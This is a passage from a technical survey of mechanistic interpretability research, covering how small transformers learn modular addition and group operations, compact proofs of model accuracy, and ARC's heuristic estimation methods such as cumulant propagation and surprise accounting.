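3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. It adds up the results for several frequencies and chooses the c with the highest total.

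The right answer makes a + b − c a multiple of 113, so its cosine is exactly 1. With a single frequency, the best wrong answers score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985. The right answer leads by only about 0.0015, so a small error anywhere in the network could put a wrong answer ahead. For the inputs 50 and 80 and the frequency 14, these wrong answers are 9 and 25. Both are 8 away from the right answer, 17, and 14 × 8 = 112, which is one less than 113.

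Using several frequencies solves the problem because each one gives different wrong answers a score close to the right answer's. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are 16 away from it, would score 2.59. That lead of about 2.4 is more than 1,500 times the lead from one frequency.

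### The evidence for the algorithm

This network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs, but took around 10,000 passes through them to get the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

Part of the evidence comes from the Fourier transform, which splits a function into waves of different frequencies. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had noticeable strength in the weights that convert the inputs, and the later parts of the network used only five of those. A weighted sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) accounted for 95% of the variation in the output scores.

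Nanda and colleagues also found that the loss rose significantly when they removed any of the five frequencies from the output scores, and fell by 70% when they removed everything else. The algorithm uses ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When they removed those directions, the loss was 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from rating all 113 answers equally likely.

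They then used the algorithm to study training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the wave mechanism was already forming, though the loss on new pairs hardly moved. The loss dropped only afterwards, as the network shed its memorised answers. The loss alone would therefore suggest a sudden change, although the weights were changing gradually.

This is strong evidence that the network uses these waves, but weaker evidence about how it multiplies them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency accounted for at least 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing the activations with the formula raised the loss by only 3%. But a ReLU neuron adds its inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative, and the formula doesn't explain how those steps multiply the waves. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*,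 object that this account describes what enters and leaves the neuron layer but treats the layer as a black box.

### The clock and the pizza

According to Yip and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that similar transformers can learn a different algorithm, depending on how their attention works. They called this algorithm the "pizza", and the one Nanda and colleagues described became known as the "clock".

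The pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two points on the circle. Suppose a is at 80 degrees and b is at 20. Their average lies in the direction of 50 degrees, at a distance of cos(30°), or 0.87, from the centre. The neurons then double the angle to 100 degrees, which is the angle for a + b. The score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock's score has only the second factor. When a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, their average is close to the centre and the first factor is close to zero, so this frequency hardly helps to choose an answer.

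Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the neurons double the angle by running every input. Yip and colleagues worked out how. Each neuron has its own phase φ, and its contribution to the score for c is proportional to

ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ)

If there were a neuron for every phase, the sum would become an integral, which equals ⅔·cos(w(a + b − c)). With a finite number of neurons, the sum approximates this integral, and each neuron contributes one rectangle. If a + b and c are both 0, the integral is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons would give 0.785, and sixteen would give 0.693. In the trained network, the phase in a neuron's output weights was almost exactly twice the phase in its input weights, as the formula requires.

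Both algorithms use the same waves and favour the same answers, so the earlier evidence of waves in the weights doesn't show which one a network uses. The output scores can also mislead. Yip and colleagues were puzzled that the scores of supposed pizza networks looked more like the clock's formula. They found that these networks also use weaker waves at twice each main frequency, which compensate when the two points are nearly opposite.

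Another correction concerned networks trained to multiply modulo a prime. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that these networks use all frequencies equally, which made their algorithm look much less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the waves chosen for the analysis. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of some fixed base, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. Their product is 3⁸, which equals 3², or 2, because the powers repeat every six steps. When the waves are functions of the exponent instead of the number itself, only a few frequencies matter, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents.

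Waves also appear in other kinds of networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric structure in an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures. The number of frequencies varies widely between architectures, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different circuits all implement a single abstract algorithm.

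### Two explanations of a card shuffle

Addition modulo 113 is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements that can always be undone. Shuffling is another example. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and a network can learn to predict the combined effect of one shuffle followed by another.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the account of addition to tasks such as combining two shuffles of a deck of cards. Each shuffle can be assigned a matrix so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one shuffle after the other. They proposed that the network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs and picks the shuffle whose matrix best fits the product. Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and proposed instead that the neurons sort shuffles into sets called cosets, such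 as all the shuffles that move the card in place 1 to place 3.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine. A simplified version of their own explanation uses one neuron for each pair of places i and j, and a list v of five different numbers, one for each place. Suppose the first shuffle moves a card from place i to place m, and the second shuffle moves a card from place n to place j. The neuron's activation is

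ReLU(vₙ − vₘ)

and the output weights count it against every answer that moves a card from i to j. If the two shuffles together really do this, then m and n are the same place and the activation is 0. The right answer therefore gets no penalty. For a wrong answer, the five differences vₙ − vₘ that count against it add up to zero but are not all zero, so at least one is positive and the answer gets a penalty. If v is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the right answer leads by at least 1 on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles.

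Two kinds of four-dimensional matrices are available for this task, and Chughtai, Chan and Nanda were puzzled that networks learn one much more often than the other. This explanation also accounts for that difference. Wu and colleagues calculated that the common kind needs as few as 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 100.

Stander and colleagues had supported their coset explanation with causal interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that the explanation cannot fit and got qualitatively similar results. The interventions could have refuted the explanation, but their results were only weak evidence for it.

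### What makes a proof compact

Yip and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both looked for stricter evidence, using a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). A compact proof is a checkable proof that a network's accuracy is at least some number b, and it takes less computation than running the network on every input. It consists of a program that calculates b from the weights, a mathematical argument that the program never returns more than the true accuracy for any weights, and a record of the program's run. The length of the proof therefore depends mainly on how many operations the program carries out.

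Researchers use their explanation of the network to design a faster program. The program that Wu and colleagues wrote for shuffles works in four steps:

1. It constructs an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network. Because of the symmetry of the explanation, one run is enough to find the lead for all pairs of shuffles.
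3. It calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which this difference is too small to cancel the lead.

In the simplified example, the lead is 1. If every real score is within 0.4 of the idealised one, the lead can shrink by at most 0.8, so the real network is right. If the scores are only known to be within 0.6, the lead could shrink by 1.2, so the proof fails, although the network may still be right. A wrong explanation can make the bound too low but never too high, so readers can trust the bound without trusting the explanation.

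A program that always returns 0% gives a correct but useless lower bound on accuracy, which researchers call vacuous. Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy, but it requires no understanding of the model and quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible inputs grows. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high accuracy with little computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore regard compact proofs as a way to judge both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

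### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested their method on Max-of-K, the task of finding the largest of K numbers. In their main experiment, K is 4 and the numbers are drawn at random from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. They trained 151 transformers from different random seeds, each with one attention head, no neuron layer and about 8,300 weights. The average accuracy was 99.92%.

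In the algorithm, the head puts most of its attention on the largest number and copies that number to the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.44 on average. For the sequence 10, 7, 12, 9, the 12 gets 90% of the attention. For 11, 11, 12, 11, it still gets 53%. The copying works less well for numbers up to about 6, but only about one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

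Two other parts of the network have little effect. One makes the attention depend on the order of the numbers, and accuracy stayed practically the same when Gross and colleagues set that part to zero. The other is a direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the attention head.

### A proof step by step

The cubic proof, as Gross and colleagues call it, checks combinations of three numbers instead of four. In the sequence 40, 12, 55, 30, the largest number is 55, and the last number, 30, has a special role because the network gives its answer at that position.

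1. **Replace the sequence with simpler ones.** The program considers sequences with at most three different numbers, such as 40, 40, 55, 30 and 12, 12, 55, 30. If the network is right on all the simpler sequences made from the same numbers, with the same largest and last number, it is also right on the original.
2. **Assume the worst order.** Since the order of the numbers has only a small effect, the program uses the least favourable one instead of checking them all.
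3. **Check the combinations.** There are about 87,000 combinations of a largest, a last and a third number, with a few possible counts for each. The program calculates some tables from the weights once and uses them to check every combination.
4. **Count the sequences.** A sequence counts as right only if all its simpler versions passed. The share of sequences that count as right is the bound.

Step 1 works because attention adds up contributions from the numbers in the sequence. If we ignore order, the lead of 55 over any particular wrong answer, multiplied by a positive factor, is a sum with one term for each number. Suppose 55 and 30 together contribute 10, each 40 contributes −3 and each 12 contributes 1. The scaled lead is then 10 − 6 = 4 with two 40s and 10 + 2 = 12 with two 12s. The original sequence has one of each, so its scaled lead is 10 − 3 + 1 = 8, halfway between the other two.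 If the lead is positive in both simpler sequences, it is therefore positive in the original.

The average bound for the 151 networks was 95.3%. The program used about 34 million operations, while running a network on every input takes about 140 trillion. The network is right on nearly all the sequences that the proof fails to cover.

The saving in computation grows with K. For K = 20, running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate at 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof gave an average bound of 88.4% in under two minutes. Both bounds hold only for numbers drawn uniformly at random.

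### Shorter proofs have looser bounds

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies. One runs the network on every input, one is the cubic proof, and the other 100 are even shorter because they avoid checking every combination of three numbers. These shorter proofs calculate the worst case for different parts of the network separately and add the results, which gives a weaker bound if the worst cases can't happen together.

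For example, suppose one part contributes 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1. Another contributes between 9 and 11 when y = 0 and between −1 and 1 when y = 1. The true minimum of the sum is 9. Adding the separate minimums gives only 0 − 1 = −1, because the first occurs at y = 0 and the second at y = 1. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the second part's average for each y (10 or 0) into the first part. The first part is then always 10 and the remainder is at least −1, so the bound is 10 − 1 = 9.

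These are some of the average results for K = 4:

| How the proof works | Operations | Lower bound on accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% (exact) | 2³⁰ |
| Checks combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Avoids them, with the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Avoids them, without the trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Also simplifies the attention as far as possible | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

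The last column gives an estimate of how many numbers one would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, if the assumptions behind the proof are correct. Proofs with fewer of these unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter, which supports the idea that understanding a network better allows a shorter proof.

The quality of the explanation also matters for proofs of the same length. The short proofs that simplify the attention assume a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. Their bounds were higher for networks that fit this pattern more closely. For the simplest type of proof, the fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bounds. Gross and colleagues consider this evidence preliminary. They also concede that they gained no qualitatively new insights into the networks from the proofs, and that they could not much shorten the part about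 copying.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle they identify is what they call structureless errors. An explanation never matches a trained network exactly, and the small differences often have no visible pattern. Suppose a score is the sum of 100 terms, and the explanation gets each one wrong by 0.01. If the errors are as likely to be positive as negative, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 1. When the right answer leads by 0.5, the network is almost certainly right, but a proof has to allow for an error of 1 unless it can rule out the case where all the errors have the same sign.

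This happened in Max-of-K. The attention depends on a product of several weight matrices, and a single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, describes that product very well. To avoid the computation of multiplying the full matrices, Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each one first. Each simplification caused only a small error. But when they assumed that these errors combine in the worst possible way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound became vacuous. They knew of no way to rule out the worst case except by multiplying the full matrices.

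They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, better interpretability would not solve the problem, because the missing step concerns the noise rather than the algorithm. They suggest that researchers may have to accept heuristic estimates of typical errors instead of worst-case proofs.

### Proofs for other networks

Max-of-K networks have no neuron layer, so Yip and colleagues extended the method to the neurons of pizza networks. If the neurons approximate an integral, the total error has a bound that depends on how steep the curve is and how far apart the phases are. Calculating this bound takes time proportional to the number of weights and doesn't require running the network on every pair of inputs. They count the result as meaningful if the error is smaller than the average size of the integral. The result supports their explanation of the neuron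 layer, but it is much weaker than a bound on the network's accuracy.

Wu and colleagues did prove lower bounds on accuracy. For 100 networks trained on shuffles of five cards, the programs based on their explanation gave an average bound of 50.4%. The bound was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and 0% for about half. The programs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input, and this advantage would grow for larger groups.

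They examined the failures and found that 45 of the 100 networks did not fit the explanation. In some, v was not the same list for all neurons, and in others, neurons for some pairs of places were missing. The average bound for the remaining 55 was 91.7%. All 100 networks had the properties described by the two earlier teams, so without the proofs it would have been easy to assume that the new explanation covered them all.

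The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. This doesn't show that the explanation is false, and Wu and colleagues agree that it captures something real. They had to make choices to turn an informal explanation into a program, and some of those choices may have been too pessimistic. So a low bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, even though a high bound is strong evidence for one.

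All these proofs required researchers to analyse a particular task by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to automate this for language models. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with a single list of features. If εₗ is the error of this description at layer l, then

εₗ ≤ Kₗ·εₗ₋₁ + (new error at layer l)

where Kₗ limits how much the layer can magnify a difference in its input. With K = 3 and a new error of 0.1 at each layer, the limit grows from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 over four layers. This is the same problem as in Max-of-K, since the proof has to assume that every layer magnifies the error as much as it can.

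Some of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron, and a ReLU's response to their sum differs from the sum of its responses to each feature. In a 33-million-weight model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature typically accounted for only 30% of the total feature strength at a neuron. An extra penalty in training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. A stronger penalty raised it to 80% but increased the reconstruction error by about 20%. The resulting bounds are meaningful for a single layer of neurons but still vacuous for the whole model.

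### Bounding what a coarse description omits

If small errors are the obstacle, one solution would be a general theory of which details can safely be ignored. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) hope to adapt one from renormalisation, a set of methods in physics for replacing a detailed description of a system with a coarser one that still predicts large-scale measurements. For some physical systems, physicists can prove that the omitted details hardly affect those measurements.

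Greenspan and colleagues want a similar statement about networks. A researcher would choose a quantity X to protect, such as the model's performance on a task, and a tolerance ε. The method would return a short list of important features and a guarantee that changes to everything else, including rare and potentially catastrophic ones, can't change X by more than ε. They call this property separation of scales. A strict limit would be better, but they consider a probabilistic one more achievable.

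It is hard to decide what is unimportant. Suppose a direction in the activations has the value 1 on one input in a million and 0 on all others. It accounts for almost none of the variation, so a method that ranks directions by variation would discard it. But if a later layer multiplies it by 100, it can completely change the output on that input. Greenspan and colleagues list a similar risk of their approach, that a feature seems to fade from the coarser description but still has a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour.

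In physics, nearby parts usually interact most strongly, which helps limit how far small disturbances can spread. It is unclear what "nearby" should mean in a neural network. Greenspan and colleagues suggest several possibilities, such as neighbouring words in a text or inputs that the network treats as similar, but expect researchers will have to find the right notion by experiment.

Their paper is a research agenda and does not prove such a guarantee for any network. It proposes a toy model for studying separation of scales and a general tool for extracting descriptions at different levels of detail, but leaves developing both to future work. Greenspan and colleagues expect guarantees to be possible in toy models first, and acknowledge that the guarantees may be weaker in realistic networks or require too much computation for the largest ones.

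## Estimating what a network does from its structure

The compact proofs in the previous section had to allow for small errors all adding up, even where they almost certainly cancel. ARC, the organisation that built the ten-weight network, instead uses heuristic reasoning, which estimates the typical total error but does not guarantee a strict bound on it.

ARC also proposes that an explanation of a trained model amounts to a mechanistic estimate of its loss, meaning one deduced from the weights rather than generalised from sampled inputs. Such explanations are easier to judge than most of those in earlier sections, because anyone can check the estimate against the measured loss and compare the computation each required.

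### Deduction without generalisation

Suppose a network has 20 on/off inputs, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0. Suppose we then run the network on 100 of the 2²⁰ possible input combinations, and it outputs 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimate, as ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes it, would be 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because the runs show the outputs for only those 100 combinations and the estimated average for the rest stays at 0.

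If the network always outputs 1, this estimate is very inaccurate. ARC believes that there must then be a short structural reason for the constant output. This is a form of the no-coincidence conjecture, which the next section discusses. ARC also believes that the estimate should change only when someone supplies that reason.

The same caution looks more sensible in number theory. Take a function that is +1 for whole numbers with an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 for the others. Suppose we want to estimate its average up to 2³⁰, about a billion, after checking only the numbers from 1 to 8. Three of these give +1 and five give −1, so generalising from them gives an estimate of −0.25. If we instead presume that the unchecked numbers average out to 0, the estimate is −2/2³⁰, which is practically 0. The second estimate is much closer to the truth, since mathematicians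 have proved that the two kinds of number are about equally common in the long run.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which uses this function as an example, acknowledges that "mechanistic" has no clear definition. ARC's usual rule is never to assume that an object's unseen behaviour resembles its seen behaviour. The rule also covers parts of a network, so a correlation between two neurons on 100 samples doesn't justify assuming that they are correlated in general. The rule allows someone to choose at random which numbers to check, as long as they don't treat the results as evidence about the rest.

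### Presuming independence

*Research update* illustrates how such an estimate improves. The task is to add up the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Before any calculation, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate for all 20 is 90. The digit for √101 turns out to be 5, which changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, and the estimate returns to 90. After all 20 digits have been calculated, the estimate is exact.

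Finding the first digit doesn't change the estimates for the others, because we treat quantities as independent until there is a specific reason not to. This is called the presumption of independence.

Estimating a network's behavior from its structure can take far less work than measuring it directly. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions to hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the conditions separately takes about three million samples, while measuring the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. But if the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The method therefore depends on finding the correlations that matter, and it does not reveal any that were missed.

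### Carrying a distribution through the layers

Cumulant propagation applies this kind of reasoning to networks. It starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of the activations one layer at a time. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order ones are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The higher-order ones are all zero for a normal distribution (a bell curve), so they measure how far a distribution departs from that shape.

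Consider the network ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)), where x₁ and x₂ are independent draws from the standard bell curve. We can estimate its average output without running it:

1. **First ReLUs.** The mean of ReLU(x₁) is the integral of x·e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) from 0 to infinity, which equals 1/√(2π), or 0.399. Its mean square is ½, because positive numbers contribute half of the original mean square of 1. The variance is therefore 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. The same holds for ReLU(x₂).
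2. **Subtraction.** The means cancel and the variances add, so the difference has mean 0, variance 0.682 and standard deviation 0.826.
3. **Last ReLU.** If we treat the difference as normal, the average output is 0.399 × 0.826 = 0.329.

The exact answer is 1/(2√π), or about 0.282, so the estimate is 17% too high. The error arises because the difference isn't normally distributed, since it is exactly 0 whenever both inputs are negative. The third-order cumulant is zero by symmetry, and including the fourth-order one lowers the estimate to 0.313.

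The approximation improves as the network gets wider. If we add up 100 independent copies of the difference and divide by 10 before the last ReLU, the result is very close to normally distributed, and the three steps above give an answer only about 0.05% too high.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extend this calculation to cumulants of any order K. One difficulty is that neurons in later layers are correlated. If two neurons receive standard normal inputs with covariance c, the covariance of their ReLU activations is

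0.25c + 0.080c² + …

In a layer of 256 neurons, c is typically around 1/16 for two different neurons, and the first term alone gives 98% of the total. But for a neuron paired with itself, c is 1, and the first term gives only 73%. Wu and colleagues therefore handle combinations that repeat a neuron separately. When they left out this adjustment and a related one, the error no longer fell as the networks became wider.

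### Results against sampling

Wu and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons with random weights and normally distributed inputs. In these networks, every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. Their algorithm uses the weights of one particular network to estimate that network's average output, whereas the infinite-width theories in the section on training usually average over the weights.

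Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks with a fixed number of layers of width n, the mean squared error can be made to fall in proportion to 1/nᴷ. When the target error is small enough, the best version needs a factor of n less computation than sampling. The proofs cover polynomial activation functions, but Wu and colleagues expect them to extend to others, such as ReLU.

Experiments tested the algorithm on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, using about 17 billion samples to find the true averages. For the same amount of computation, the algorithm's error was about 1,000 times lower than that of sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling when it included fourth-order cumulants.

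Wu and colleagues tested their algorithm on rare events. They estimated the probability that a neuron's weighted sum exceeds 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. If the true probability is one in 570,000, sampling finds no cases 99% of the time, and when it does find one, its estimate is about 100 times too high. The algorithm's relative error was under 30% at such probabilities. The comparison has to use relative error because, as *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out, always guessing zero gives a very small absolute error.

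These are average-case results over random weights, so they don't rule out a large error for a particular network. Depth is another limitation, since the error bound that Wu and colleagues conjecture for L hidden layers is proportional to (L/n)ᴷ and so grows with L. They also counted arithmetic operations instead of running time, and their current programs spend most of that time on steps that involve few operations. A comment on *ARC progress update* adds that many of the series involved never strictly converge, which starts to matter at high precision.

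In June 2026, ARC announced a contest to improve on these algorithms. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep in the first phase, then 1,024 wide and 16 deep in the second, with entries due by 17 October. The first phase's ratio of depth to width, 1/8, was four times that of the eight-layer networks on which the original algorithm struggled. But the contest allowed sampling and hybrid methods, according to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*, so a good score would not show that an entry was mechanistic.

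### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for every network. Its matching sampling principle states, in a first version, that every architecture has an estimation procedure, and every choice of weights has a short explanation, such that for any number N the procedure

1. takes about as much computation as running the network N times,
2. has a squared error of at most (variance of the output)/N, which is the average squared error from N random samples, and
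3. is mechanistic.

The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights, and the procedure receives both.

An explanation could satisfy this version by simply stating the network's average output. To prevent this, ARC gives the network a second input, the context, and requires the procedure to do well on average over random contexts. In chess, for example, the context might be a starting position, and the quantity to estimate might be one program's chance of beating another from that position. If the context is 30 bits long, there are about a billion possible contexts, too many for a short explanation to list the answer for each.

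ARC asks only that mechanistic estimates match sampling, because some facts have no structure to exploit. Suppose the output depends on only ten on/off inputs, and a coin toss set the output for each of the 1,024 combinations to 0 or 1. With time for 512 runs, sampling typically misses the true average by about 2.2 percentage points. A mechanistic procedure can check 512 different combinations and assume that the others average 50%, which reduces the typical error to 1.1 points. No explanation could do much better without listing the outputs.

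The principle's weakness is its third condition, because ARC can't define "mechanistic". Ordinary sampling already meets the first condition, and meets the second on average, so the whole claim depends on the third. *Low probability estimation*, the summary of a talk by Jacob Hilton of ARC, suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but it can't do so until somebody defines "mechanistic" independently. Researchers can still judge particular algorithms without a definition. For example, cumulant propagation is clearly not sampling.

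### Counting surprise in bits

ARC's second, stricter measure, called surprise accounting, measures how many coincidences one has to accept to believe an explanation and how surprising the network's performance remains given that explanation. An observation that had a 1 in 2ᵏ chance counts as k bits of surprise.

For example, suppose a circuit with eight switches outputs 1 on all 256 combinations. Someone who checks every combination, expecting 0 or 1 with equal probability each time, accumulates 256 bits of surprise. Now suppose the last gate combines two signals, each of which could be any of the eight switches or its opposite. Learning that the gate is an OR instead of an AND gives 1 bit of surprise, and learning that the second signal is the opposite of the first gives 4 bits, since this was one of 16 possibilities. Those two facts guarantee an output of 1, so the total surprise is 5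 bits.

ARC considers a model fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. If only one random choice of weights in 2⁴⁰ would do as well as the trained ones, training has supplied about 40 bits. An explanation with a total surprise well above 40 bits then relies on coincidences that training doesn't account for. A contributor to this work concedes, in the discussion of *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, that the accounting remains somewhat ambiguous and informal.

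### Forty bits for ten weights

The smallest of the *AlgZoo* models in this case study is the ten-weight network, which finds the position of the smaller of two numbers. With the hand-built weights from the first section, the two orders of 1 and 2 give

| Input | p, q | p′, q′ | Scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, 1 | Second position |
| (1, 2) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −1 | First position |

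Both answers point to the 1. The trained network has almost the same structure. The difference between its two scores is ax − by, where a and b are positive and take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. In four of these regions, it is enough for the correct coefficient to be larger. In the other two, which contain most of the line x = y, a and b should be equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048.

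This mismatch determines the error rate. The network switches its answer where ax = by, on a line whose slope is about 1 ± 1/2,048 instead of 1. Near 45 degrees, a small change in slope turns a line by half as many radians, so the angle between the two lines is 1/4,096. The network is wrong between them, both where the numbers are positive and where they are negative, for a total angle of 1/2,048. Two independent draws from the standard bell curve are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The error rate is therefore

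(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/12,900

which ARC rounds to 1 in 13,000. It is very close to the measured rate.

Rescaling the neurons so that their input weights are 1 and −1 costs no surprise, because it works for any weights and leaves the function unchanged. The remaining steps cost 40 bits:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
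| Which of a and b is larger in four regions | 4 |
| That a and b agree to one part in 2¹¹ in the other two regions | 22 |

The error rate is no longer surprising after these checks, so nothing has to be added. ARC says 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make a and b almost equal. But it did not measure that amount, and the only firm limit it mentions is the storage space for the weights, which would be 320 bits at 32 bits per weight. The claim of full understanding is convincing here mainly because the argument is so complete, not because of the comparison in bits.

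### From four neurons to sixteen

The next model has four hidden neurons and 32 weights, and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC could still have checked every linear region, but this would have taken too many bits to count as understanding. Instead, it used approximate symmetries to treat similar regions together, and produced two estimates that require different amounts of computation. Both are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this model, but is less sure than for the smaller one. It also used the analysis to build an improved version by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

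With 16 hidden neurons and 432 weights, the third model finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Checking every region is now hopeless, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable job and found five. These are the quantities they approximate, with their values after the sequence 1, 3, 2:

| Neuron | Approximate activation | After 1, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The maximum before the latest number | 3 |
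| 4 | How much the latest number raised the maximum | 0 |
| 7 | The maximum minus the latest number | 1 |
| 6 | The same, leaving out the second-latest number | 0 |
| 1 | The same, leaving out the third-latest number | 1 |

Each maximum is taken over a set that includes 0, so it is never negative. The maxima can be derived from the weights using the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b. For example, neuron 7 adds the activations of neurons 2 and 4 to get the previous maximum, 3, and subtracts the latest number, 2.

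Leaving numbers out is useful because the maximum falls only when the omitted number is the largest, and it then falls to the second-largest. Here, neuron 6 is lower than neuron 7 by 1, so the omitted 3 was the largest number and the next-largest is 2. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that keeps all ten such maxima and reaches 99% accuracy.

The hand-built network needs 22 hidden neurons, but the trained one has only 16, so the trained network must work at least partly in another way. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons with those in its own design. It also hadn't accounted for the approximation errors, which grow as the neurons become more complex. The five descriptions therefore don't lead to an estimate of the model's accuracy, and ARC considers its explanation incomplete.

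### Attempts to finish the job

ARC has challenged others to estimate this model's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and would regard success as a major breakthrough. Since one estimate could be right by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and testing the method on many altered versions of the model.

Soon after ARC published its post, one reader modelled neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 using the largest number so far, the second-largest, and the time since the largest appeared. This accounted for 99.2% of the variation in their activations, but the reader had not examined ten of the other neurons. A second reader set all inputs except the two largest to zero and found that accuracy rose to 100%. Someone replied asking for a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, with correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed. The second reader then worked out which ReLUs are active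 for each pair of positions, so that the rest of the calculation is ordinary linear algebra.

That analysis tracks only the two largest numbers. The network makes no mistakes when the other eight are zero, so its 4.7% error rate on ordinary sequences must come from those eight. The analysis may well describe the main mechanism correctly and still be unable to predict how often the mechanism fails.

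A commenter on *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) claims to have solved the problem completely, with an accuracy of 0.953019 computed from the weights. The supporting code is private. The commenter reports that this figure matches sampling to all six digits, with a residual of exactly zero. This is a reason for doubt, because even an estimate from a million samples would normally be off by about 0.0002, so an independent calculation should differ slightly from it. The exact match suggests that both numbers came from the same samples. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, says that explaining the *AlgZoo* models would be a huge milestone.

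### Whether a good estimate is an explanation

Someone who guessed 95% for every network of this kind would be almost exactly right about the 432-weight model without looking at it, so a single accurate number is not an explanation. Testing many altered networks rules out this guess, but an error rate still can't distinguish a network that fails on near-ties from one that fails on large numbers, as the section on training showed.

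The argument behind an estimate contains more than the number itself if it lets us answer new questions about the network. For the ten-weight network, we can also use the analysis that gives 1 in 13,000 to predict that the network is always wrong on pairs between the two lines. This makes the version of the matching sampling principle with random contexts much more convincing than the first version. Random networks have learned nothing that needs explaining, so the results for them hardly bear on whether an estimate's argument explains a network.

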